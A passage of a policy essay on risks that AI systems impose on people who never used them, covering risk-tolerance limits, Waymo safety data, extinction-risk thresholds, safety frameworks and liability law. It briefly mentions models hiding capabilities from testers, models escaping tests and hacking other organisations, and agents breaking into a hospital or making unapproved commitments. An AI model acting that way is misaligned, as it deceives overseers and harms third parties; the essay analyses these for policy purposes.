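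Many people would consider the second system worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes that simply adding up harms leaves no room for extra caution about large disasters, though such caution seems reasonable. After the first few deaths from the invented agent, investigators could find the fault, the company could pay the families and a regulator could order it to stop. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to do this. Hansson similarly argues that good and bad luck even out over thousands of car crashes but not over a nuclear war, because people would not get another try.

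Bostrom's calculation leaves out the same consideration. It would also justify killing 97% of humanity today so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, provided nobody knew in advance who would survive, because each person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would find that plan monstrous, even if a fair lottery chose the survivors.

People not yet born also matter. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today, and Häggström criticises him for it. If the loss of all future generations counts, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. Contractualists find this harder to argue, because people who never exist can't have a complaint. They can still appeal to the interests of living people, many of whom care a great deal about what happens after they die.

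Developers who risk such a disaster are risking other people's lives, even if the risk might seem fairer than the one Jeb faced because the developers would die too. Drivers who speed risk their passengers' lives as well as their own, but the passengers can at least demand to get out. If nobody can get out and nobody will be left to receive compensation, a developer has to provide whatever it owes people for the risk beforehand, by taking better precautions and giving them a real power to stop it.

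## How low the risk to non-users should be, and who sets the limit

Some risk will remain whatever precautions a developer takes, so the developer has to decide how much precaution is enough. Engineers and safety regulators have faced the same problem with power stations, chemical works and cars. Several have expressed the acceptable risk as a number, usually a lower one for people who have not chosen to take the risk.

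### Starr's thousandfold difference

The best-known estimate of how much lower the risk to non-users should be than the risk to users comes from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who wanted to know how safe nuclear power would have to be. In a 1969 paper in *Science*, he assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a rough balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. If so, accident statistics would show which risks people found acceptable.

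Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for each activity and compared them with the activity's benefit. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and private flying, by roughly what the average participant spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones, such as electricity supply, by what they added to the average person's income. At the same level of benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones.

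The difference looks larger per hour than per year. Suppose a skier has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in each hour on the slopes and skis for 50 hours a year. Suppose also that the electricity supply gives everyone a one-in-a-billion chance of dying in every hour of the year. The hourly risks differ by a factor of 1,000, but the yearly risks are about 50 in a million and 9 in a million, a factor of less than six. Someone who can never get away from a hazard has good reason to care about the yearly total.

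Starr's assumption about trial and error is also doubtful. Otway and Cohen (1975) pointed out in *Revealed Preferences* that researchers can ask people what they prefer instead of inferring it from what they do. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues did this in 1978 with 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses. The participants rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and judged how safe each should be. They thought most of the risks were too high. Accident statistics may therefore show only what people have put up with.

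The participants wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks. But those risks also tended to be new, poorly understood and hard to control, and the participants wanted stricter standards for risks with those features too, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the lack of choice. Also, 76 people from one town can't represent everybody. The study somewhat supports Starr's view that people judge imposed risks more harshly, but it doesn't support treating 1,000 as a fixed ratio.

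### The British limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes a much smaller distinction. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives three levels for one person's yearly risk of death:

- 1 in 1,000 is the most that any large group of workers should face for much of their working lives.
- 1 in 10,000 is the most that members of the public should face when somebody imposes a risk on them "in the wider interest of society".
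- 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" for workers and the public alike, though companies must still take any further precautions that are reasonably practicable.

A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Between the upper and lower levels, people may have to tolerate a risk, but only if the company has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time. This means the company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A factory that exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 50,000 is within the limit, but it still has to fit a cheap valve that would reduce that risk. HSE thus gives each person some protection that other people's gains cannot override, and weighs costs against benefits for risks below the upper limit.

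According to the safety consultancy Risktec, the workers' upper limit of 1 in 1,000 was roughly the risk that high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced. HSE then set the public's limit ten times lower. It did not derive either figure from a theory of consent. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

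A low average risk can also hide a much higher risk to some people. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of dying from a gas explosion, fire or carbon monoxide poisoning in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, below even the lowest level. HSE acted anyway, because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young. An AI system could similarly pose a tiny average risk to non-users but a serious risk to a few of them.

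The limits also work poorly for products that reach enormous numbers of people. The hypothetical agent in the previous section would kill about 100 non-users a year, even though the risk to each is at the broadly acceptable level. At the public limit of 1 in 10,000, it would kill 10,000. HSE recognises that a total can be unacceptable even when each individual's risk is low.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a group of installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. The criterion therefore rests on a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may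 not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam.

### Whether the limits still stand

The British limits remain in use. HSE (2025) says it does not intend to change the principles of its framework. In March 2026, the UK government said that it was not reviewing the framework, but that the nuclear industry had come to apply it too cautiously. For example, the nuclear regulator's target for the radiation dose that a site gives the public is 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

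The government promised that an expert panel would define the framework's terms for the nuclear industry by June 2026. At the end of September, some clarifications of "risk definitions" were more than 90 days late, according to *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). The numbers remain in place, but officials are still working out how to apply them to nuclear sites.

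The review that prompted these changes also recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Ministers answer to voters, which gives their decision more authority than an inspector's. But a minister who has promised cheap electricity also has a reason to judge a power station's risk tolerable, and a government that wants to win a race in AI could have a similar reason to accept the risk from AI.

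### Driverless cars and the people outside them

With driverless cars, researchers can measure the risk that an AI product poses to outsiders and compare it with the risk from the human drivers it replaces. Waymo, whose cars residents attacked in Chandler, runs a driverless taxi service and publishes its crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

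Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then raises the human crash rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault.

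On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that caused serious injury or death fell by 95%. The results for people outside any car were also good:

| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

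The injury figures do not separate Waymo's passengers from people in other vehicles, but airbag data allow a rough comparison. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95% rarer than the equivalent crashes for human drivers. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those that set off an airbag only in another vehicle, which fell by a little more than half, from about 0.55 to 0.24 per million miles. On this measure, people in the other vehicles benefited too, but less than Waymo's passengers.

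Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes a list of the crashes so that other researchers can check its work. The 32% correction, however, is a national estimate that may not fit these cities. To match the police data, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so a cyclist who fell while swerving to avoid a Waymo would not count. The figures are also of little use for comparing deaths alone. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles, so they would have been involved in only three or four over the distance that Waymo covered.

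None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the result for pedestrians. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer for them on city streets is strong.

### The pedestrian who never agreed

A pedestrian in Phoenix never agreed to share the streets with either Waymo's cars or human drivers. When a Waymo replaces a human-driven car, her risk falls, and it would be odd for her to insist on the human driver. If the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, Waymo adds a car to the road and the pedestrian's risk rises slightly. At the rates in the table, though, about 13 miles of Waymo's driving injure as many pedestrians as one mile of human driving.

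Human driving is a low standard of safety, so the comparison is a good answer to someone who wants human drivers back but a less satisfactory one to someone who wants safe streets. Drivers kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year in the United States, or about 1 in 50,000 of the population. That is within HSE's limit for the public but far above the broadly acceptable level, so HSE's approach would require every reasonably practicable improvement. Under that approach, Waymo could not justify delaying a cheap repair to a known fault by pointing out that people drive worse.

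The residents of Chandler also could not have seen these results in 2018, because Waymo produced them by driving hundreds of millions of miles, many of them around Phoenix. Waymo conducts a formal safety review before it sends cars onto public roads, but the residents still had to trust the company and the officials who allowed its cars there.

A regulator could address much of the pedestrian's complaint by judging the risk to people outside the car separately. Suppose a driverless car halved injuries to its passengers but doubled injuries to pedestrians. It might still reduce injuries overall. A rule that driverless cars must be at least as safe as human drivers for everyone outside the car would ban it. Waymo's cars would meet that rule on present figures. The rule would not give the pedestrian a right to refuse the risk, but it would stop a company from making its customers safer by putting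 her in more danger.

### The Faust parameter

General-purpose models allow no such comparison, because they have no equivalent of miles driven and no human does the same mix of work. The worst outcome that some researchers fear, human extinction, has never happened, so nobody can calculate its rate from past cases. Some people have instead tried to say what chance of it they would accept.

In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. The name refers to the scholar in the legend who trades his soul for knowledge. Aaronson put his own Faust parameter at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things could wipe out humanity, and AI might save us from them.

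With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He does not rest his case on this calculation, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. People cross the street even though doing so has some minute chance of setting off events that end in a global catastrophe. He declines to give his own Faust parameter but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at well over 10%.

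HSE's criterion for industrial accidents is much stricter than Aaronson's. It allows at most a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people. With the same number of expected deaths, the limit for an accident that killed eight billion would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never intended its criterion for accidents this large, and no company could prove that it met such a limit. Aaronson could also reply that a chemical plant doesn't offer to protect humanity from other disasters. But governments clearly don't apply his 2% standard to other dangerous industries.

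Aaronson treats the Faust parameter as a matter of personal judgement, but a developer who would accept a 2% chance of extinction can't take that risk without imposing it on people who would accept none.

### How the risk accumulates

Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Suppose that every release has a probability *p* of causing extinction, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones. The probability that at least one of *n* releases does so is:

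1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is 2%, the total risk of extinction is 18% after 10 releases and passes 50% at the 35th, even though nobody accepted a risk above 2% for any single release.

The real risk would change from one release to the next. If many similar models have caused no disaster, the next one is probably less dangerous than people first thought. A much more capable model could be more dangerous, and its predecessors' safety might be weak evidence that it is safe. The formula still shows why limiting the risk from each release does little unless somebody also limits the total.

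To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, each release could have a risk of at most about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. No company can work out its share, because it doesn't know how many models its rivals will release. A government, or several together, would have to divide up the permitted risk and measure it. Estimates from experts and forecasters so far differ too much to show whether any model was within such a limit.

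### Who decides now

People running a project have made this kind of decision for everyone else before. In 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that testing it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that more work on it was "highly desirable". The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite, but almost nobody outside the project knew that there was a decision to make.

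Drug companies once had similar freedom. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models before release, describes how an American company launched a liquid form of an antibacterial drug in 1937. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The drug contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA has no single numerical limit on risk, but a company cannot overrule its decision.

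An American company could legally train any AI model in 2024 while "accepting any level of risk", according to *Certified Safe*. Developers mostly set their own limits, in documents called safety frameworks. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, for which the company wrote the tests, thresholds and rules itself. OpenAI tested each model's abilities in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. It rated the danger in each from low to critical, and the highest rating determined whether it could release the model.

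OpenAI's 2025 revision focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The invented agent, which kills 100 people a year, would not reach that level. The thresholds also describe what a model can do, such as help a beginner make a biological weapon, rather than how likely anyone is to die. OpenAI also says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A drug company could not justify lowering its standards by pointing to a competitor that had done so.

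Häggström's more basic objection is that developers' tests can't cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model might hide what it can do if it recognises a test. The results are then reliable only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, which is one of the things the testers need to find out. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small.

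The European Union gives an outside body a larger role. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. A developer that signs must set its own "risk acceptance criteria" for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. The criteria must include measurable levels of danger, with a margin for error, and the developer must explain why meeting them makes the risk acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It must also show its safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code is binding, and the Commission can fine companies that break that law.

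This is closer to drug regulation, because officials can challenge a developer's reasoning. But the developer still proposes the limit and does not need the Commission's approval before each release. Two companies could set different limits for the same danger, and non-users would have no say in either.

In the United States, several large companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but someone else has to decide whether those rules allow too much risk.

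OpenAI's framework, the European code and the American commitments announced so far set no separate limit for non-users. The framework and the code still protect non-users from some dangers, since most victims of a biological weapon would never have used the model that helped to make it. They offer much less protection to people like Scott Shambaugh or the customers of PocketOS, whose losses were far too small to count as catastrophes.

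### Setting a limit without a number

*Certified Safe* would give a regulator the main decision, as in American aviation. Before a release, the regulator would list the requirements the model had to meet, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments would be difficult. A regulator with the authority to set a risk limit might therefore still be unable to tell whether a model met it.

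HSE's approach partly avoids this problem. Companies must take reasonably practicable precautions even when nobody can calculate the risk exactly. HSE also asks for stricter precautions as the uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible, and it does not treat a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. An AI regulator could do the same with agents. For example, it could require that an agent working on a test system have no access to live data, even without knowing how many databases agents delete each year.

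Reasonable precautions are not enough when the risk is extinction. A company could take every affordable precaution and still leave a 2% risk, so there has to be a limit above which it may not proceed. Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to enforce a precise limit, but a regulator could refuse permission until the developer had shown that the risk was very small. Häggström's calculation suggests that the regulator should add up the risks from every company's releases.

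## Liability and compensation for people harmed by AI they did not use

No limit on risk will prevent every accident, so AI systems will harm some people who never used them. Those people can sue for compensation. A lawsuit can't give them the choice they never had about accepting the risk, but it may cover their losses. Companies that expect to pay for harm also have a reason to prevent it.

Suppose a design firm leaves an AI agent running overnight to collect prices from suppliers' websites. The agent breaks into a hospital's network and disables it. A patient misses urgent treatment and loses a kidney, the hospital spends $3 million on repairs, and the caterer that runs the hospital's canteen loses a week's sales. None of the three has dealt with the design firm or the agent's developer.

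### What the bystander never accepted

A patient who develops PML on natalizumab after a clear warning will usually find it hard to sue. The manufacturer can argue that it warned her neurologist and, where courts follow section 6(c), that reasonable doctors prescribe the drug. Many courts also recognise assumption of risk, a defence that reduces or eliminates compensation for someone who knowingly and freely accepted a danger, such as a skier on an ordinary slope.

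AI users have often also given up part of their claim by contract. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have limited the company's liability to a user to the greater of $100 or the fees the user paid in the past year. A court may refuse to enforce such a limit after a serious injury, but the user first has to argue that it shouldn't apply.

The hospital patient did not accept the danger or agree to any terms, so neither defence works against him. The design firm and the developer may have agreed which of them pays for accidents, but that does not reduce what they owe him. Such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators either, according to an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit covered in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

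Having no contract also hurts the patient, because he can't sue over a promise nobody made to him. He has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs even between strangers. He can claim for negligence, which requires proof that somebody was careless, or under strict liability, which does not.

### Negligence claims against the user

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the design firm owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury. He has a good case if the firm gave the agent far more access than it needed or ignored earlier break-ins. But if the firm bought a reputable agent, kept its safeguards on and had no warning of trouble, a court could decide that it took reasonable care, and the patient would get nothing from the firm.

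In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. Negligence is inadequate for compensating bystanders because it leaves them to bear the risk that remains despite reasonable care.

Courts could instead treat an AI agent like an employee. An employer has to pay for harm an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly argues in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

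Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, prefers to compare the agent to an independent contractor when the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the method. A homeowner who hires a roofer is not generally liable for how the roofer works. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the agent agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would hold the developer or deployer responsible for letting the agent make such a commitment without asking the user.

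That is fair to the man in Davos, but it could reward users for supervising their agents less. Yao reduces this problem by making users share the blame if they knowingly gave an agent wide freedom or ignored warning signs. Schneier's rule would still be easier for bystanders, because they would not have to work out who controlled which step before deciding whom to sue.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. But a patient harmed by the system must still prove that somebody was careless.

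Someone harmed by an AI agent also has to find its operator. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh remained anonymous. A court can order a website to reveal who owns an account, but the owner may have given a false name, and few people would pay a lawyer to pursue someone who may have no money. The agent also ran on models from several companies, so Shambaugh would have struggled to choose a developer to sue.

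### Negligence claims against the developer

The developer usually has more money than the user and more control over what an agent can do. But it is less directly involved in the accident. It may never have heard of the hospital, and it can argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in by an agent collecting prices.

Yao takes this argument seriously, because neither the user nor the developer can predict an agent's exact steps. The law professor Anat Lior has argued that courts can ask whether this kind of failure was foreseeable, even if the particular failure was not. Since AI models broke into several organisations' systems in 2026, developers would find it hard to deny that it was. Yao replies that Lior's approach can establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but not how to divide the blame between user and developer.

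The patient would also have to show what the developer did wrong when it tested, released or monitored the model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that this is difficult while standards of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. The company also holds much of the evidence. Lior told Axios that victims don't always need that evidence, since a court can infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light. A court might reason similarly about an agent that breaks into a hospital. It would be less likely to infer fault in the case of an applicant like Mary Louis, because a low tenant score does not look like a malfunction.

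Yao proposes a standard that judges could check without understanding the model. Developers would have to make agents ask for confirmation before any action that is irreversible or affects third parties, and would have to keep tamper-evident records of what the agents did. If the records were missing, a court could assume they would have supported the victim's claim. Confirmation is a weak safeguard when users approve requests without reading them, but the records would help most bystanders.

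The caterer has the weakest claim of the three. American courts generally don't award damages in negligence for financial loss unless it follows from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock had damaged a ship's propeller, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate the company that had hired the ship and could not use it. Judges worry that one accident could otherwise lead to almost endless claims.

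If the car rental companies that lost their bookings in the PocketOS case sued the agent's developer, the same rule could block their claims unless a court treated the deleted records as damaged property. Since agents work mostly with data and money, the rule may bar claims for much of the harm they cause. A Senate bill summarised in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* would let people sue developers over financial and reputational harm as well as injuries.

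### Strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI much like activities the law classes as abnormally dangerous. People harmed by such activities can demand compensation even if those responsible took reasonable precautions. Weil gives the examples of a person hit by rubble from a dynamite blast and a person whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger.

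The American Law Institute's test for such activities has two parts. The activity must not be in common usage, and it must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks frontier AI clearly meets the first part, because few organisations have the computing power to train these models, but he expects courts to disagree about the second. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they consider AI socially useful. A claim against the design firm would be even weaker, because running an agent has become an ordinary business activity.

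The patient could instead claim that the agent was a defective product. American courts have accepted such claims from bystanders since the 1960s. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly faulty drive shaft crossed the road and hit another car. The California Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer.

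Courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Even under product liability, the patient in many states would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so he would again need to know how the developer built the agent.

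The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. The institute argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see" while the evidence stays inside a few companies. A second model bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer and cancel contracts that push the developer's liability onto smaller businesses. Those businesses often can't test or repair the underlying model, so this bill would place more of the cost on the company best able to prevent the harm.

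### The White House's preference for lawsuits

These gaps became a political issue in the summer of 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that nobody could yet say who was legally responsible.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He has also said that the government will not shield AI companies from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October a White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

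Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that legal experts doubted whether existing law was strong enough to deal with this kind of harm. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. It can apply when a company deliberately sends an agent into someone else's system. In March, for example, a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from users' Amazon accounts because the users had agreed to the agent's access but Amazon had not. The law is much less useful when nobody intended the agent to enter the system.

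Weil told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody liable if an agent did something a person could go to prison for. He is right that there is a gap when the developer and the user were both careful, but he overstates the problem for civil claims, since Hugging Face could still try to prove negligence. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

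US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. It would apply to both operators and developers, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so a victim suing a developer would still have to show what limits would have been reasonable.

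Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the bill as a way to make suing easier for third parties. Trahan's approach fits Bessent's principle better than current law does. If the administration wants lawsuits to serve in place of regulation, Congress will probably have to change what victims must prove.

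### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even without proof of carelessness, and it explicitly counts software as a product. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. A company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

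The directive originally applied to products that companies put on the market "after 9 December 2026". The old rules cover only products sold before that date, so neither set would have applied to a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December". The new rules therefore cover products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026.

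Any natural person can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work. The hospital patient could therefore claim for his kidney and the resulting loss of earnings. The hospital and the caterer could not, because they are not natural persons. Mary Louis could not claim either, because losing a flat is not one of the listed kinds of damage. A damaged reputation would not be enough for Shambaugh, who would also need a medically recognised injury.

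The patient must still prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his injury. Once his claim looks plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if:

- the developer does not disclose that evidence;
- the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
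- the agent obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming a careless user or relying on a contract. If the developer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

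The developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence for some products. It can also show that it never put the product on the market or into service, which may rule out claims for accidents during testing. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Users are not usually manufacturers, so the patient would have to sue the design firm under national law.

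Each member state must also pass its own law to put the directive into effect. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported draft laws in about a third of member states in June. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People usually can't enforce a directive against a private company, so an injured Austrian may have to wait for the Austrian law or sue the state for being late.

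In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove carelessness, including by some users of AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted the proposal back, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the EU's AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The new Product Liability Directive already covers that kind of accident, so her side has a stronger argument about careless users, financial losses and harm during testing.

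### Paying without blame: the vaccine programme

Even under the EU's directive, the patient gets nothing if the agent was as safe as people could reasonably expect. A well-made vaccine can also injure someone, and in such cases the United States pays compensation through the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created the program in 1986 because lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market in the early 1980s.

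A tax on each vaccine dose pays for the programme. The tax is 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so it adds $2.25 to a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. An injured person claims against the government, not the manufacturer, and does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists injuries and the time within which each must appear. For example, if a severe allergic reaction starts within four hours of certain vaccines, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. A person with an unlisted injury must prove that the vaccine caused it.

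The injury must generally have lasted more than six months, required surgery in hospital, or caused death. The programme pays for medical care, lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, often even when the claim fails. By mid-2025, it had compensated about 12,000 people, at a total cost of more than $5 billion, and dismissed slightly more claims than it had paid.

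Because doctors knew how the polio virus spread and could identify the disease, Congress was able to extend the programme to bystanders who caught polio from a vaccinated person.

Critics object that the programme has become slow and adversarial, and that government lawyers contest claims Congress meant to settle quickly. The law allows only eight judges, known as special masters, to hear these claims. Inflation has reduced the value of the $250,000 limits by about two-thirds since 1986. Manufacturers also receive broad protection from lawsuits over vaccine design, which removes one reason to make vaccines safer. COVID-19 vaccines fell under a much less generous scheme, which by mid-2025 had paid fewer than 50 of more than 13,000 claims about COVID-19 products.

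A tax on AI developers' revenue could finance a similar fund, which could pay the hospital patient without a long argument over blame. But officials can't yet write a reliable table of AI injuries, and a general-purpose agent can harm people in far more ways than a vaccine can. A fund would be more practical for driverless cars, where the injuries are familiar and the vehicles record what happened. The tax should be higher for companies whose systems cause more harm, since a flat tax would give a careless developer no reason to improve.

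### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

No system of compensation can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the developer would be bankrupt after paying $10 billion, so its expected payment is at most 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and the other 99% of the expected harm falls on somebody else.

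A developer that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has less financial reason to buy precautions. If a developer worth $10 billion had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a $1 billion safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $5 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $50 million. A safeguard that reduced the damage to $100 billion would save the developer nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. Its managers might still buy these safeguards because they don't want to hurt people, but not because of the threat of a lawsuit. Some AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion, which reduces the problem for them but does not remove it.

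In a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil accepts that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms. He has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases, where the victims survive and the developer can still pay. If an AI agent disabled one hospital through a fault that might have disabled thousands, the court would also make the developer pay for some of that wider risk.

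In the example, a developer that could expect ten smaller lawsuits over the same fault would have to pay an extra $990 million in each to replace the missing $9.9 billion. This would not work if the disaster came without smaller accidents first. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that juries may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. Congress or the states might be able to write a new rule, but courts could still strike down awards this large.

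Governments could also require developers to carry insurance. With $50 billion of cover, the developer in the example could pay $60 billion after a disaster, so victims' expected compensation would rise to $600 million, or 6% of the expected harm. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more if they were bad. But insurers have little experience of AI accidents to base their prices on, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies.

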